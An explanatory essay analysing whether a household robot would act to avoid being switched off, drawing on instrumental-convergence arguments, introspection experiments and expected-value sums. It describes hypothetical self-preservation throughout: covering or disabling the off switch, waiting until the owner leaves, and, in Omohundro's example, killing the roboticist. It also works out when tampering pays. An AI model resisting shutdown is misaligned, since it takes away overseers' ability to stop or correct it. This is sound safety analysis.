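# Would a capable household robot protect itself from being switched off?

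## The household robot, its off switch and the argument in outline

In the study of artificial intelligence (AI), self-preservation means any behaviour that keeps a system running, and the term does not imply feeling or instinct. Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing harm, have argued since the 2000s over whether machines built for other purposes would show it. A household robot is a useful case because its purpose is ordinary. Someone building a machine to cook and clean has little reason to give it a wish to survive, and the people it works for will expect to be able to switch it off.

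In 1951, Alan Turing suggested that people might keep machines that think in a subservient position by turning off the power at strategic moments, though he thought that the species should still feel humbled. The computer scientist Stuart Russell included the passage in his slides for a workshop (Russell, 2017). The opposing argument is that a robot good enough at housework would act to keep its own power on, even if no one had built that tendency into it.

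Suppose the robot has wheels, two arms and an off switch on its back. Its owner asks for one cup of coffee, a bounded task that ends when the cup arrives. Later the owner asks it to run the house, which means keeping the kitchen stocked, the floors clean and the laundry done. This is a standing task because it has no set end. During either task, the owner may reach for the switch at any moment, because the robot is about to scald the cat or because it is noisy and the owner wants to sleep.

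### Goals, rewards and plans

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with a final goal. The Future of Life Institute's *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?* gives the example of a distance runner whose final goal is to complete a marathon and whose instrumental goals include buying new trainers and building up stamina. For the robot on its first morning, delivering the cup is the final goal, while finding the kitchen and filling the kettle are instrumental goals. The dispute is about whether staying switched on is also an instrumental goal.

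Describing a robot as having goals, wants and beliefs need not imply that it has an inner life. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that all such words can be read metaphorically without weakening the arguments, because a system that can carry out complex plans towards an objective will act as if it had those mental states.

Engineers call the rule that maps what a robot observes to what it does the robot's policy, whether the rule is written or learned. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of the situation in which the policy operates. It lists the possible states (the robot is in the hall, the cup is empty, the power is on), the actions open to the robot in each state, the chance that an action leads from one state to another, and the rewards, which are numbers that score how well things are going. The chances depend only on the present state and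 the action taken, so the description of the state has to include any history that matters. If the model includes being off as a state, the robot can do nothing to leave that state and delivers no more coffee once in it. But the designer decides what the model includes, and an MDP of the kitchen is still valid if it leaves out the switch.

Because outcomes are uncertain, a policy that aims at reward has to compare expected values. An expected value is the sum of the possible rewards, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a delivered cup is worth 1 and a missing cup 0, and there is a one in ten chance that the owner presses the switch before the coffee is ready. If nothing else can go wrong, leaving the switch alone has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Suppose the robot can also first fit a cover over the switch, which rules out a press but carries a 2 per cent risk of ruining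 the coffee through delay. The expected value of that plan is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.98, which is higher than that of leaving the switch alone. The reward contains no term for survival, so the difference comes entirely from the coffee. If the chance of a press is only one in a hundred, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.99 and becomes the better plan.

A robot might never do such a calculation. When the front sensor of a robot vacuum cleaner detects a drop, a rule reverses the wheels. The machine reacts to the stimulus and doesn't need to predict the fall. A planning robot uses a model of the world to estimate where each possible action would lead, then picks the one with the best estimate. Reactions can also keep a machine running, as when a rule sends it back to its charger, but somebody wrote or trained that protective behaviour. The argument about the off switch concerns protective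 behaviour that nobody wrote or trained, and that appears in the robot's plans because it helps with the coffee.

### Having a reason, representing it and acting on it

Discussions of the off switch often conflate three claims: that the robot has a reason to stay on, that it represents this reason, and that it acts on it.

Here, having a reason means having what researchers call an incentive. An agent has an incentive to influence something if doing so would better achieve its goals, whether or not the agent notices this. With the first set of numbers above, the robot would deliver more coffee by covering the switch, so it has an incentive to cover it even if its model doesn't include the switch.

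To represent the reason, the robot also needs a self-model, the part of its model of the world that represents the robot itself, such as its body, abilities, likely behaviour, goals or switch. It must also represent that pressing the switch would leave the cup empty. A robot could model its own arms well enough to pour without spilling and still not represent that connection.

A robot that has made the connection doesn't have to act on it either. It might compute both expected values, find that covering the switch has the higher one, and still leave the switch exposed because its designers ranked deference above every errand. Deference here means leaving a person free to stop the robot, and stopping when told to.

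The three claims need different evidence. Reasoning alone can establish whether a given task creates an incentive, but not what a particular robot represents, because that depends on how engineers built and trained it. Behaviour is also ambiguous, since a robot that rolls out of its owner's reach may be protecting its ability to fetch the coffee or merely avoiding a collision.

### The argument in five premises

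The argument outlined below starts from competence, meaning reliable success at varied household tasks in homes not used in the robot's training.

- P1: Housework in an unfamiliar home needs planning with a model of the world. This is false if learned reactions, with no prediction of results, can reach the same competence.
- P2: That model comes to include the robot, its switch and what being off does to its task. This is false if a robot can do the work with a model that leaves the switch out, or that contains it as one more red object with no bearing on the coffee.
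- P3: For most tasks, staying on raises the chance of success. This is false if most tasks are so short, or so easy for someone else to finish, that a press of the switch seldom changes the result.
- P4: The robot chooses actions by their effect on its goals. This is false if its policy selects actions on other grounds, for instance by copying what people did in its training examples, even where it could predict the outcome.
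- P5: Nothing else it wants or believes outweighs this reason. This is false if the robot gives more weight to deference than to the task, or takes the owner's reaching for the switch as a sign that the task has gone wrong.
- Conclusion: It will act to avoid being switched off.

P3 gives the reason for the robot to avoid being switched off, P1 and P2 establish that its model includes that reason, and P4 and P5 establish that the robot acts on it. Rejecting any one premise blocks this argument, but the conclusion might still hold on other grounds, such as a manufacturer's rule that the robot protect itself. The conclusion covers mild conduct, such as asking the owner to wait until the kettle has boiled, as well as alarming conduct, such as bolting a plate over the switch.

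P2 is false for a chess program. *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) objects that such a program has goals only relative to the search space in which its designers defined them. That space contains positions and moves but no plug, so no amount of computing power will lead the program to a plan for guarding one. The post anticipates the reply that some algorithms have a wider search space. A household robot may be one, because its plans range over the rooms that contain it, its owner and its switch.

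### Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He posted the paper online in November 2007 (Omohundro, 2007) and published it in conference proceedings in February 2008 (Omohundro, 2008). The published version opens with a chess-playing robot that, without special precautions, will resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines, and acquire resources with no regard for anyone's safety.

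In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he argued that the robot would resist being unplugged. The robot has a utility function, a rule that assigns each outcome a number according to its desirability, and its function rewards winning chess games against good players. A future in which the robot is unplugged contains no games, so it has very low utility, and a robot that maximises expected utility will adopt the subgoal of preventing it. If the robot believes that the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill the roboticist, because its utility function concerns only chess and includes no penalty for murder.

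Omohundro's own arguments for P2 and P4 rest on self-improvement. In the March 2008 talk whose transcript he posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he reasoned that a system able to alter its own software could gain or lose a great deal by doing so, and will therefore be driven to model itself carefully and to remove inconsistencies in its preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can drive in circles forever, using up fuel without ending up better off. A system that repairs every such fault comes, in the limit, to behave like the rational agent of economic theory, whether its builders started from neural networks or theorem provers. A household robot may be unable to rewrite its own software, in which case P2 and P4 need other support. In the five-premise argument, the support for P2 has to come from the demands of housework.

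From the beginning, the claim covered only "sufficiently advanced" systems and allowed that designers could counteract the drives. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro added that the logic fails for "perverse" goals such as turning oneself off, but he thought such goals were irrelevant to most real systems. His one sentence was that if your goal is to play good chess, and being turned off means playing none, then you should try to keep yourself from being turned off. The word "should" makes this a claim about reasons, whereas his 2008 statement that the robot *will* resist was a prediction about behaviour.

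The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis is that attaining certain instrumental goals would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Self-preservation is first on his list. If an agent has a goal that extends some way into the future, then in many scenarios it could act on that goal later if it still exists. It therefore has an instrumental reason to keep existing, even if its designers placed no value on its survival.

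Bostrom hedged nearly every part of this claim. The agent's goal has to concern the future, and the agent will care about its survival "to some degree", under a fairly wide range of conditions. He also doubted that the survival of a particular body need matter much to software that can copy itself or switch bodies. Similarly, a household robot loses less by being switched off if its owner has a second one. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" as well because it suggests an urge, whereas people can have instrumental reasons to do something, such as filing a tax return, without having a drive to do it.

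Bostrom distinguished more carefully than Omohundro between having a reason and noticing it. He wrote of reasons that "apply to and are recognized by" an agent, and held that recognition becomes more likely, other things being equal, as intelligence increases. He therefore concentrated on a hypothetical superintelligence, far better than any human at working out means to ends. A robot that can run a house may be much less capable than that. Even for an agent that recognises its reasons, he thought that one could predict the pursuit of the instrumental goal but not the particular actions. Chin (2026) restates the argument with similar caution in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*. A capable system with a specific goal may have a reason to stay active, but it does not follow that every AI system will protect itself.

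Russell applied the argument to a household robot. In an essay for BBVA OpenMind, he credited Omohundro with the observation and said it had nothing to do with biological instinct. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016), he wrote that a robot whose only directive was to fetch coffee would have a strong incentive to disable its off switch. The best-known wording, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead," comes from his 2017 talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*.

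Taken alone, the remark amounts to P3 for a single task, but the story Russell told around it also includes P2, P4 and P5. His robot considers how it might fail, realises that someone might switch it off, and decides to disable the switch, so it already has the model that P2 describes and chooses in the way that P4 describes. P5 holds because coffee is the robot's only objective, so nothing competes with the errand. P1 has no counterpart in the story, or in Omohundro or Bostrom. All three men began with a machine that already plans towards a goal, so none of them needed to show that a job like housework requires one.

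## What household competence requires a robot to know about itself

A robot working in an unfamiliar home can't practise there for long. It may have to find the kettle, work out how to use the hob and carry a full cup past a dog, and few owners would tolerate repeated spills while it learned. This is the main reason to believe P1, that housework in an unfamiliar home needs planning with a model of the world. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2022) uses the term "agentic planning" for making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. He considers it a powerful and general way to act in complex, novel surroundings that leave little room for trial and error.

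Carlsmith also gives reasons for doubt. His impression is that people have often been wrong when they argued that a machine would need the same abilities humans use for a task. The self-driving cars of 2022, for example, had little broad understanding of what was going on around them, though one might have expected them to need it. A squirrel that buries nuts for the winter looks as if it is planning, but the behaviour alone doesn't prove that it is. A robot might similarly fold shirts by turning camera images into joint movements, without predicting what the finished shirt will look like.

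The doubt is stronger for single chores than for running a household. A robot folding a shirt can choose its next movement from how the shirt looks, so learned reactions may be enough. Running a household includes jobs whose effects appear hours later, such as taking a chicken out of the freezer in the morning so that someone can roast it at six. A policy trained in enough homes might learn a reaction for that too, and no one has shown that it couldn't. P1 is therefore unproven as a claim about what housework strictly needs.

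The argument holds even if a household robot could be competent without planning. Carlsmith points out that if the cheapest way to make tables uses flammable wood, people who want tables will get flammable ones, even if they would happily buy nonflammable ones. Similarly, if planning is the cheapest way to make a household robot competent, engineers will build robots that plan.

### Five levels of self-model

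According to P2, the robot's model comes to include the robot itself, its switch and how being off affects its task. This involves several kinds of self-knowledge, and some chores require more of it than others.

| Level of self-model | A chore that needs it | A chore that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The body and its limits | Carrying a full laundry basket down a narrow staircase | Adding milk to the shopping list |
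| 2. Battery and running time | Cleaning every floor before guests arrive, on a battery that lasts for two thirds of them | Wiping up a spill beside the charger |
| 3. The robot's own likely behaviour | Watering the plants for a fortnight, if the robot tends to lose old instructions and must leave itself a note | Watering one plant now |
| 4. Its own goals and what they favour | Handing over a half-cooked dinner to a guest and explaining what it was trying to make | Stirring the sauce |
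| 5. The switch and the people who use it | Baking bread in a house where the owner switches the robot off at ten every night | Unloading the dishwasher at noon |

The levels start with the body and move outwards, but a robot doesn't have to acquire them in that order. It might learn about its switch from a manual while still misjudging the length of its arms.

A designer can also replace a level of self-knowledge with a rule. A vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger at 15 per cent battery and then resumes where it stopped will eventually finish the floor without estimating how long its battery lasts. The rule is not enough when guests are due at six, because the robot then has to work out whether it can finish the floor, including any recharging, before they arrive. Such deadlines are common in households, and they make it useful for the robot to forecast its own running time.

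### From charging to the switch

Suppose the floors take three hours to clean, the battery lasts two hours, recharging takes one, and the owner switches the robot off at ten. The job takes four hours including the recharge, so the robot has to start by six. If its model includes the battery but not the owner's habit, it may start at seven, clean until nine, charge until ten, and leave an hour of cleaning undone. For scheduling, the hour on the charger and the hours after ten are alike, because the robot can't clean during either.

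The forecast matters more when the owner is away. If the robot shuts down on Friday evening and the family is away until Monday, nobody will restart it, and the cat will go unfed for the weekend. A robot that plans well around charging, interruptions and absences already predicts when it will not be running and what will go undone. This argument for P2 assumes only the abilities that ordinary housekeeping requires.

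However, the robot could treat ten o'clock as a fixed fact to work around, like a shop's closing time. To protect itself from the switch, it needs a model in which its own conduct affects whether the owner presses it. A competent robot would have reason to learn this. If the owner keeps stopping it because it vacuums during phone calls, a good housekeeper would learn to vacuum later. Once the robot has learned that noise leads the owner to press the switch, it knows one way to influence whether it is switched off. It could use this knowledge to be considerate, but also to wait until the owner has gone out before starting a job that the owner would have stopped.

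Carlsmith calls a much fuller understanding strategic awareness. A planner has it if its models can represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping various forms of power over people and the real-world environment. Such a system could predict the results of resisting a shutdown roughly as accurately as a person could, and it would use the same models to plan. Strategic awareness comes in degrees, and P2 requires only a little of it. A robot could satisfy P2 by representing one switch, one owner and one unfinished floor. It might correctly predict that covering the switch would keep it running tonight, but fail to predict that the owner would send it back to the shop tomorrow.

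People use the phrase "modelling its own incentives" for three kinds of knowledge, which can hide this difference. Suppose engineers trained the robot by rewarding it whenever its camera showed a clean floor, and it now has the goal of keeping the house in order. It might know what its training rewarded, which was clean camera images. It might know what its present goal gives it reason to do, such as charging before the guests arrive, or staying on. Or it might know how people will respond to what it does, for example that the owner will switch it off if it vacuums at midnight.

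Housework constantly requires a robot to make predictions about people, but it rarely requires knowledge of past training, just as a cook can make a good soup without remembering how she learned. The part of P2 about how being off affects the task concerns what the robot's present goal gives it reason to do, but the robot doesn't need a description of that goal. A chess program ranks moves by how likely they are to win without representing the fact that winning is its aim. Similarly, a household planner could find that the floors end up cleaner under plans in which it stays on, and rank those plans higher, without being able to explain its goal. The five-premise argument therefore depends on level 5 and on a forecast of the task, and it could hold for a robot with almost nothing at level 4.

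### Goal-like behaviour without a goal, and plans without a switch

In *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, the blogger Yvain describes a robot that moves forward, sweeps its camera, and fires a laser at any area whose blue component exceeds a threshold. Yvain argues that the robot executes behaviours and doesn't maximise or minimise anything, although anyone watching would call it a machine for getting rid of blue objects. When a grey projector casts a blue hologram, the robot shoots at the hologram again and again and ignores the projector. If someone fits its camera with a lens that makes yellow things look blue, it shoots at yellow things. It doesn't resist the lens or correct for it afterwards, because its program only scans for blue and fires.

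Yvain then adds a side module with human-level intelligence that can't read the robot's code and learns about itself only by observing what it does. The module concludes that its goal is to rid the world of blue. When the lens goes on, it realises that it is shooting yellow objects and is horrified, but the laser carries on as before. In the terms used here, the module has a level 4 self-model that is false and has no effect on the robot's behaviour.

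A cleaning robot built like Yvain's would seem to want clean floors but would never guard its switch. So apparent purpose is poor evidence that a machine represents a purpose, let alone a threat to one. But Yvain's robot is also incompetent. It fails as soon as its surroundings differ from what its designers expected, and an unfamiliar home is full of such differences. A cleaner that scrubbed every dark patch would keep scrubbing a patterned tile until its battery ran out. To do better, it would need some way to register that scrubbing has no effect on the tile, and according to P1, a competent robot predicts the results of its actions. The example is a strong objection to inferring goals from behaviour, but a weaker one to P2, which concerns robots that can cope in homes they have never seen.

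MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, is a harder case because it plans. It learns a model of a game, such as chess, Go or an Atari game, and uses the model to choose its moves, so Carlsmith counts it as an agentic planner. Yet there is no reason to think it knows that people could shut it down, and it has no way to stop them. Something like P1 is true of MuZero, while P2 is false. A system's learned model will include the off switch only if the switch is relevant to what the system has to predict.

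Self-driving cars are a closer comparison to household robots because they move among people. Although he noted that he had not investigated the matter, Carlsmith thought that they combined route planning on a limited model of the world with short-term predictions of behaviour on the road, and that this fell short of strategic awareness. A car can handle a junction without modelling the person who can switch it off. Switching off a household robot interferes more with its work, because a robot told to keep the house in order is always partway through its task, whereas a car has usually finished its journey when it is parked and switched off.

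A robot could still do many chores with a learned control policy that takes no account of its off switch. To fold or wipe, it needs information about the cloth, the table and the position of its arm, and a policy that also tracked the owner's bedtime would perform no better. The strongest case against P2 is therefore a robot that combines many such policies and uses a simple timetable to select among them. It would work well in a household with a regular routine but badly in one where plans change, and it is unclear how far engineers could extend the design. Whether such policies choose actions by their consequences is a separate question, covered under P4.

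### Where a self-model could sit

The most advanced robots of late 2025 had a layered design. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce language) handles planning, reasoning and social behaviour. A separate vision-language-action model then generates low-level commands, such as gripper positions and joint angles, which the robot converts into motor commands. Helix, from the company Figure, and Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 both used this design.

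Figure's planner had 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. This was small for the time, and the small size shortened the delay before the robot acted. Sharrock and colleagues judged that demonstrations such as unloading a dishwasher or folding clothes did not yet need more reasoning ability, because the movement model was the limiting factor. Those demonstrations therefore provide little evidence for or against P1. But they show that companies were already building planners into their robots, as the weaker version of P1 predicts.

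The movement model has to account for the body, at least implicitly, because it must produce joint angles that the arm can reach. It has little use for knowledge above level 1, which is more likely to be in the language model. On the wheeled robot that Sharrock and colleagues used, the planner could call functions to dock, undock and check the battery, which was enough for level 2. Knowledge of switches and owners could come from the language model's training text, which will have included many passages about machines and their off switches. Carlsmith remarks that training on large collections of internet text seems ill-suited to limiting what a system understands about its strategic situation. Unlike the designers of MuZero, who never had to include a concept of its own switch, a designer who wanted a household planner without that concept would have to remove it.

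A robot that knows about robots in general still needs to know which of those facts apply to its own body. The planner in *Butter-Bench* headed for the stairs until the testers told it that it had wheels. A planner might similarly know what off switches do but have no record that the body it controls has one.

The self-model might also be spread across several parts. Carlsmith describes an automated company in which one system generates plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides them into tasks. Together the four systems plan strategically for the company, though no single one does. In a home robot, a calendar could store the owner's bedtime, a battery controller could estimate the remaining hours, and the language model could combine the two when it schedules the bread. Someone inspecting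 any one part might find no self-model at level 5, though the whole robot would behave as if it had one.

### Experiments on robots and language models

In 2006, a team at Cornell University described a four-legged robot that reached level 1 by learning the shape of its own body. It had eight motorised joints, eight joint-angle sensors and two tilt sensors. The robot began with an arbitrary movement and recorded the sensor readings. A program then generated 15 models of the body that might explain the readings, and looked for the movement on which their predictions differed most, since trying it would best show which model was right. After 16 rounds, the robot used the most accurate model to work out how to move forward. When part of a leg came off, it revised the model, inferred that the leg was shorter and devised a different gait.

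The team ran this method 30 times and compared it with two methods that used random movements, giving all three about the same amount of computation. The robot identified its layout more often when it chose movements based on how much its models disagreed. The result also lends some support to P1. Robots without such a model can recover from damage by physical trial and error, but they need hundreds or thousands of tests, while this robot used 16 movements. But the self-model only reached level 1. The designers had specified in advance that the body would be some flat arrangement of eight limbs, and they gave the model no way to represent a battery, a chore or a switch.

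For language models, researchers have mostly studied level 3, the system's own likely behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict some property of their answer to a prompt, such as its second character or whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking option. They then ran the prompt separately and compared the answer with the prediction. Before special training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. After training on 30,000 examples, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o on new sets of questions rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

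Binder and colleagues tested whether the models were using inside information by training a second model on the same facts about the first. Meta's Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5 per cent accuracy, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's with only 31.8 per cent. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama did (49.4 per cent against 36.6). When the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by further training, its predictions matched the new behaviour (35.4 per cent) better than the old (21.7 per cent), although they had given it no examples of predicting the new behaviour.

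The advantage disappeared on tasks more like housework. The models could not predict features of long answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, and watering plants for two weeks is more like writing a story than producing a single character of text. GPT-4o was also slightly better than Llama at predicting whether Llama would give in when a user asked "Are you sure?" (76.5 per cent against 74.5 per cent).

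Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, add that the ability in this experiment came from extra training, and that a model could succeed by simulating its own answer without representing any of its internal states. In their own tests, four openly available models often failed to distinguish tampering with their internal activity from the effects of a misleading prompt. This matters a good deal for claims about introspection but less for a household robot. Its planner needs a correct forecast of whether the robot will get back to the pan in time, and a simulation would work as well as inner observation.

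Models' forecasts of their own behaviour look poor in a broader test. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how 12 models behaved on nine evaluations, including tests of giving in to pushback, lying under pressure and breaking rules while using tools. They asked each model to predict how often it would behave this way under different conditions, then correlated the predictions with the measured rates, where 1 is perfect tracking and 0 is none. When the models had only a description of the situation, the correlation was 0.04. Showing them the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. But the models' predictions about "capable AI agents in general" tracked their own behaviour as well, at 0.28, and the average of other models' predictions about themselves did better, at 0.35.

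Mentioning the model itself mainly made the answers more flattering. The most capable models showed no detectable advantage in self-knowledge, though a small one would fall within the margin of error. The models' predictions may also have been weak partly because any long interaction is hard to forecast, since they saw only the opening situation in the tests with many steps.

Records of past behaviour helped somewhat. A model's predictions of its own behaviour reached a correlation of 0.19 when it could see its measured history, but a separate model given the same history reached 0.28. A robot that needs to know whether it will remember to water the plants may do better to check a log of its past behaviour than to rely on its own prediction.

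After training, a model can also describe tendencies that nobody described to it, as Betley and colleagues found in 2025. For example, a model trained on insecure code can state that the code it writes is insecure (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, 2026). In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues reran the three experiments on openly available models. They trained models to take risky gambles, to write insecure code, or to play a game in which the model must get a person to say a secret word without saying it first. They then asked the models about themselves, such as whether they preferred risk or safety.

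Each network had a very small trained addition to a single layer. The share of answers that counted as self-aware was 100 per cent for the gambles, 85 per cent for the code, and 66 and 56 per cent for two secret words. The gambling and code results reach level 3. The word game comes closest to level 4, because the model was asked which word it wanted the user to say. One of the gambling questions was about how the trainers had changed the model, not about its present goals.

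This self-knowledge was also narrow. When Bozoukov and colleagues took the internal signal that produced accurate self-descriptions about gambling and applied it to code, or the reverse, only about 10 to 22 per cent of the answers counted as self-aware. A robot that can describe how it behaves when cooking might therefore be unable to describe how it behaves around its off switch. Of two reviews of the wider literature, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence that models have privileged access to their own inner states mixed, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that such access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but neither universal nor reliable.

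None of these experiments tests level 5, and a robot may not need introspection to reach it. A language model can learn from text that a machine without power does no work. The robot can learn from a manual that it has a switch on its back, and from a week in the house that the owner presses it at ten. These facts are enough to infer that a press at ten will leave the bread unbaked, so the poor results that Blandfort and Pawar report are weak evidence against P2. The planner would still have to make that inference while scheduling the bread, and a model that correctly answers questions about its switch might fail to make it then.

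## How an assigned task gives a robot a reason to stay on

P3 is the claim that most tasks give a household planner a reason to stay on, because staying on raises its chance of success. Knowing that it has a switch, and that its owner presses it at ten, would not by itself give the planner that reason. For a single task, the size of the reason is easy to calculate.

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a public Facebook argument from 2019 in which Russell described the coffee errand as a toy Markov decision process. The agent's only reward comes from fetching the coffee. There is some chance, "however small", that a person will switch the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the person. Russell claimed that the best plan for fetching the coffee must include pressing that button.

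### The break-even sum

Four states are enough to model the errand. In the first, the robot is on, the cup is undelivered and the owner can reach the switch. In the second, the robot has made the switch unusable but still has to deliver the cup. The other two, "off" and "delivered", end the errand. The robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching "delivered" and no other reward.

In the first state, the robot can either go ahead with the coffee or first prevent the owner from switching it off. If it goes ahead, the owner switches it off before delivery with probability p. If it prevents this, it incurs a penalty c, measured in coffees, which might be a risk of ruining the drink or a deduction for lateness.

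- Going ahead is worth (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 = 1 − p.
- Preventing the press is worth 1 − c.

Prevention is therefore worthwhile only if c is below p. For the switch cover in the earlier example, c was 0.02, so the cover was worth fitting only if the chance of a press was above 2 per cent.

Russell's result, that prevention is best however small the probability p of being switched off, holds only if c, the loss from taking the precaution, is zero. If that loss is even a thousandth of the value of a coffee, a robot whose owner presses the switch once in two thousand errands does better to leave the switch alone. Russell's toy problem includes no penalty for pressing the button, so his conclusion is correct within it. He made the same assumption in an earlier magazine interview, saying that "any risk to the coffee has to be countered". In a real kitchen, most precautions take time or battery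 charge, and many would annoy the owner.

A more general theorem, by Elliott Thornley, makes a similar assumption. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) explains that Thornley's agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to press the button itself. If its preferences meet certain conditions, the agent reliably tries to prevent a press whenever it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed. One condition is that the agent cares only about the outcomes it may get, and doesn't mind the act of tampering with the button. This excludes a robot that dislikes tampering, whose c would be above zero even if tampering took no time.

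Thorstad also points out that staying on may serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole. Russell's robot has only one goal, so c includes only damage to the coffee. If the robot also valued its owner's peace of mind, c would include the owner's alarm at finding a plate bolted over the switch.

In Thornley's model, a precaution lowers the chance of the button being pressed but need not eliminate it. If a cover lowers that chance from 10 to 4 per cent, the robot gains 0.06 of a coffee on average, so the cover is worth fitting only if the loss from fitting it is smaller than that.

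The value of being off may not be zero either. Suppose the robot's goal is for the owner to have coffee, whoever makes it, and the owner has a 90% chance of making a cup after switching the robot off. A press then reduces the expected number of coffees by 0.1, and with p at 0.1, prevention is worth 0.01. If the goal is for the robot itself to deliver the cup, the owner's cup doesn't count and prevention is still worth 0.1. Two robots that behave identically on an ordinary morning could therefore differ greatly in how strong a reason they have to prevent a press.

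An assigned task can also give a robot a reason to switch itself off. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) note in *AI Safety Gridworlds* that if being off counts as zero reward, an agent that expects a positive reward from carrying on can gain by preventing shutdown, while one that expects a negative reward can gain by shutting itself down. A robot that loses ten points for every broken plate and earns one for every clean plate might do best to switch itself off before it starts washing. P3 therefore depends on how the designers score the work as well as on the work itself.

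### A version that programs can learn

Leike and colleagues built a small grid warehouse that poses the same problem. The agent loses a point at every step and earns 50 points for reaching a goal. Its direct route passes through a tile that has a 50 per cent chance of stopping it for the rest of the episode. A button disables this interruption, but the agent has to take a detour to reach it. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the grid, the direct route takes 8 steps and scores 42 if nothing stops the agent, while the detour takes 12 steps and scores 38.

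The detour to press the button therefore lowers the score by 4 points. In the original version, a stopped agent keeps losing a point per step until the episode ends at 100 steps, for a total of −100. With a 50 per cent chance of interruption, the direct route averages 0.5 × 42 + 0.5 × (−100) = −29, far below the detour's 38. Pressing the button would still be the better plan if the chance of interruption were as low as about 3 per cent.

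Leike and colleagues trained two learning algorithms on the grid. Both had the same reason to press the button, but only A2C learned to do so. The other, Rainbow, ignored the interruptions, as theory had predicted, because it estimates the value of actions independently of what an interruption forces the agent to do. A system's behaviour near a switch can also mislead when the system misunderstands its surroundings. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models a text version of the grid, and one model walked straight into the interruption tile because it mistook the tile for something to collect.

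### One coffee and a year of housekeeping

If there is a 1 per cent chance that someone will press the off switch, preventing it is worth 1 per cent as much as the coffee. Few precautions take little enough effort to be worthwhile, so for a single cup the robot has a reason to stay on, but it is usually too weak to affect the best plan.

A standing task can give a robot a strong reason to stay on. Suppose the owner wants the house kept in order for a year, and each day that the robot works is worth 1. Every morning, before work starts, there is a 1 per cent chance that the owner switches the robot off for good. The robot works on the first day with probability 0.99, on the second with probability 0.99 × 0.99, and so on. Adding up these probabilities over 365 days gives 99 × (1 − 0.99³⁶⁵), or about 96.5 days of expected work. A robot that nobody could switch off would work all 365 days, so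 complete protection from being switched off is worth up to about 268.5 extra days of work.

If each switch-off lasts a day, the robot loses 1 per cent of its days, or 3.65 in the year. If the owner leaves it off for a week each time, it loses about 24 days.

| Task, with a 1 per cent risk per errand or working day | Effect of a press | Expected loss | Share of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coffee | Ends the errand | 0.01 of a coffee | 1 per cent |
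| A year of housekeeping | Off for a day | 3.65 days | 1 per cent |
| A year of housekeeping | Off for a week | About 24 days | About 7 per cent |
| A year of housekeeping | Off for good | About 268.5 days | About 74 per cent |

Duration and permanence strengthen the reason in different ways. If each interruption lasts a day, a year of housekeeping loses the same share of its value as a single coffee does, but one lasting precaution can protect the whole year's work. Ten minutes spent fitting a cover might ruin a coffee, but it is very little compared with the 3.65 days of work that interruptions would take from the year. If the robot had to refit the cover every morning, doing so would be worthwhile only if it took less than 1 per cent of a day's work.

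A permanent shutdown gives the robot a stronger reason to resist, because a single press of the switch takes away all the days it had left to work on the task. The robot's reason to resist depends on whether the task will resume. If a restart erases its instructions, switching it off at ten at night ends the task for good, even though the robot is running again by breakfast. If the owner always switches it back on in the morning and it continues the task, it has little reason to resist at night.

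Whether the robot gains from blocking its off switch also depends on how the owner is likely to respond. Suppose a cover would stop every future press, but the owner might send the robot back to the shop for good on the first day because of it. If each switch-off lasts one day, fitting the cover leaves the robot worse off when the chance of being sent back is above 1 per cent. If the robot instead faces a 1 per cent chance each day of being switched off permanently, it gains from the cover unless the chance of being sent back is above about 74 per cent. The robot therefore has little to gain from tampering if its owner only ever switches it off temporarily and takes tampering seriously.

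All these figures give a day's work next December the same value as a day's work tomorrow. Many learning systems instead discount future rewards, multiplying each by a factor below 1 for every step of delay. At a discount of 1 per cent a day, the year without any risk is worth about as much as 96.5 days of work done today, and the year with a daily risk of permanent switch-off about 49. Protection is then worth about 47 days rather than 268.5. *Human Control* (2023) accordingly limits its claim to agents trained for long-term reward, which it says "often" have an incentive to avoid shutdown because it would deprive them of future reward. A robot that counted only rewards in the next ten minutes would have little more reason to guard its switch during a year of housekeeping than during one errand.

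### The path from decision to reward

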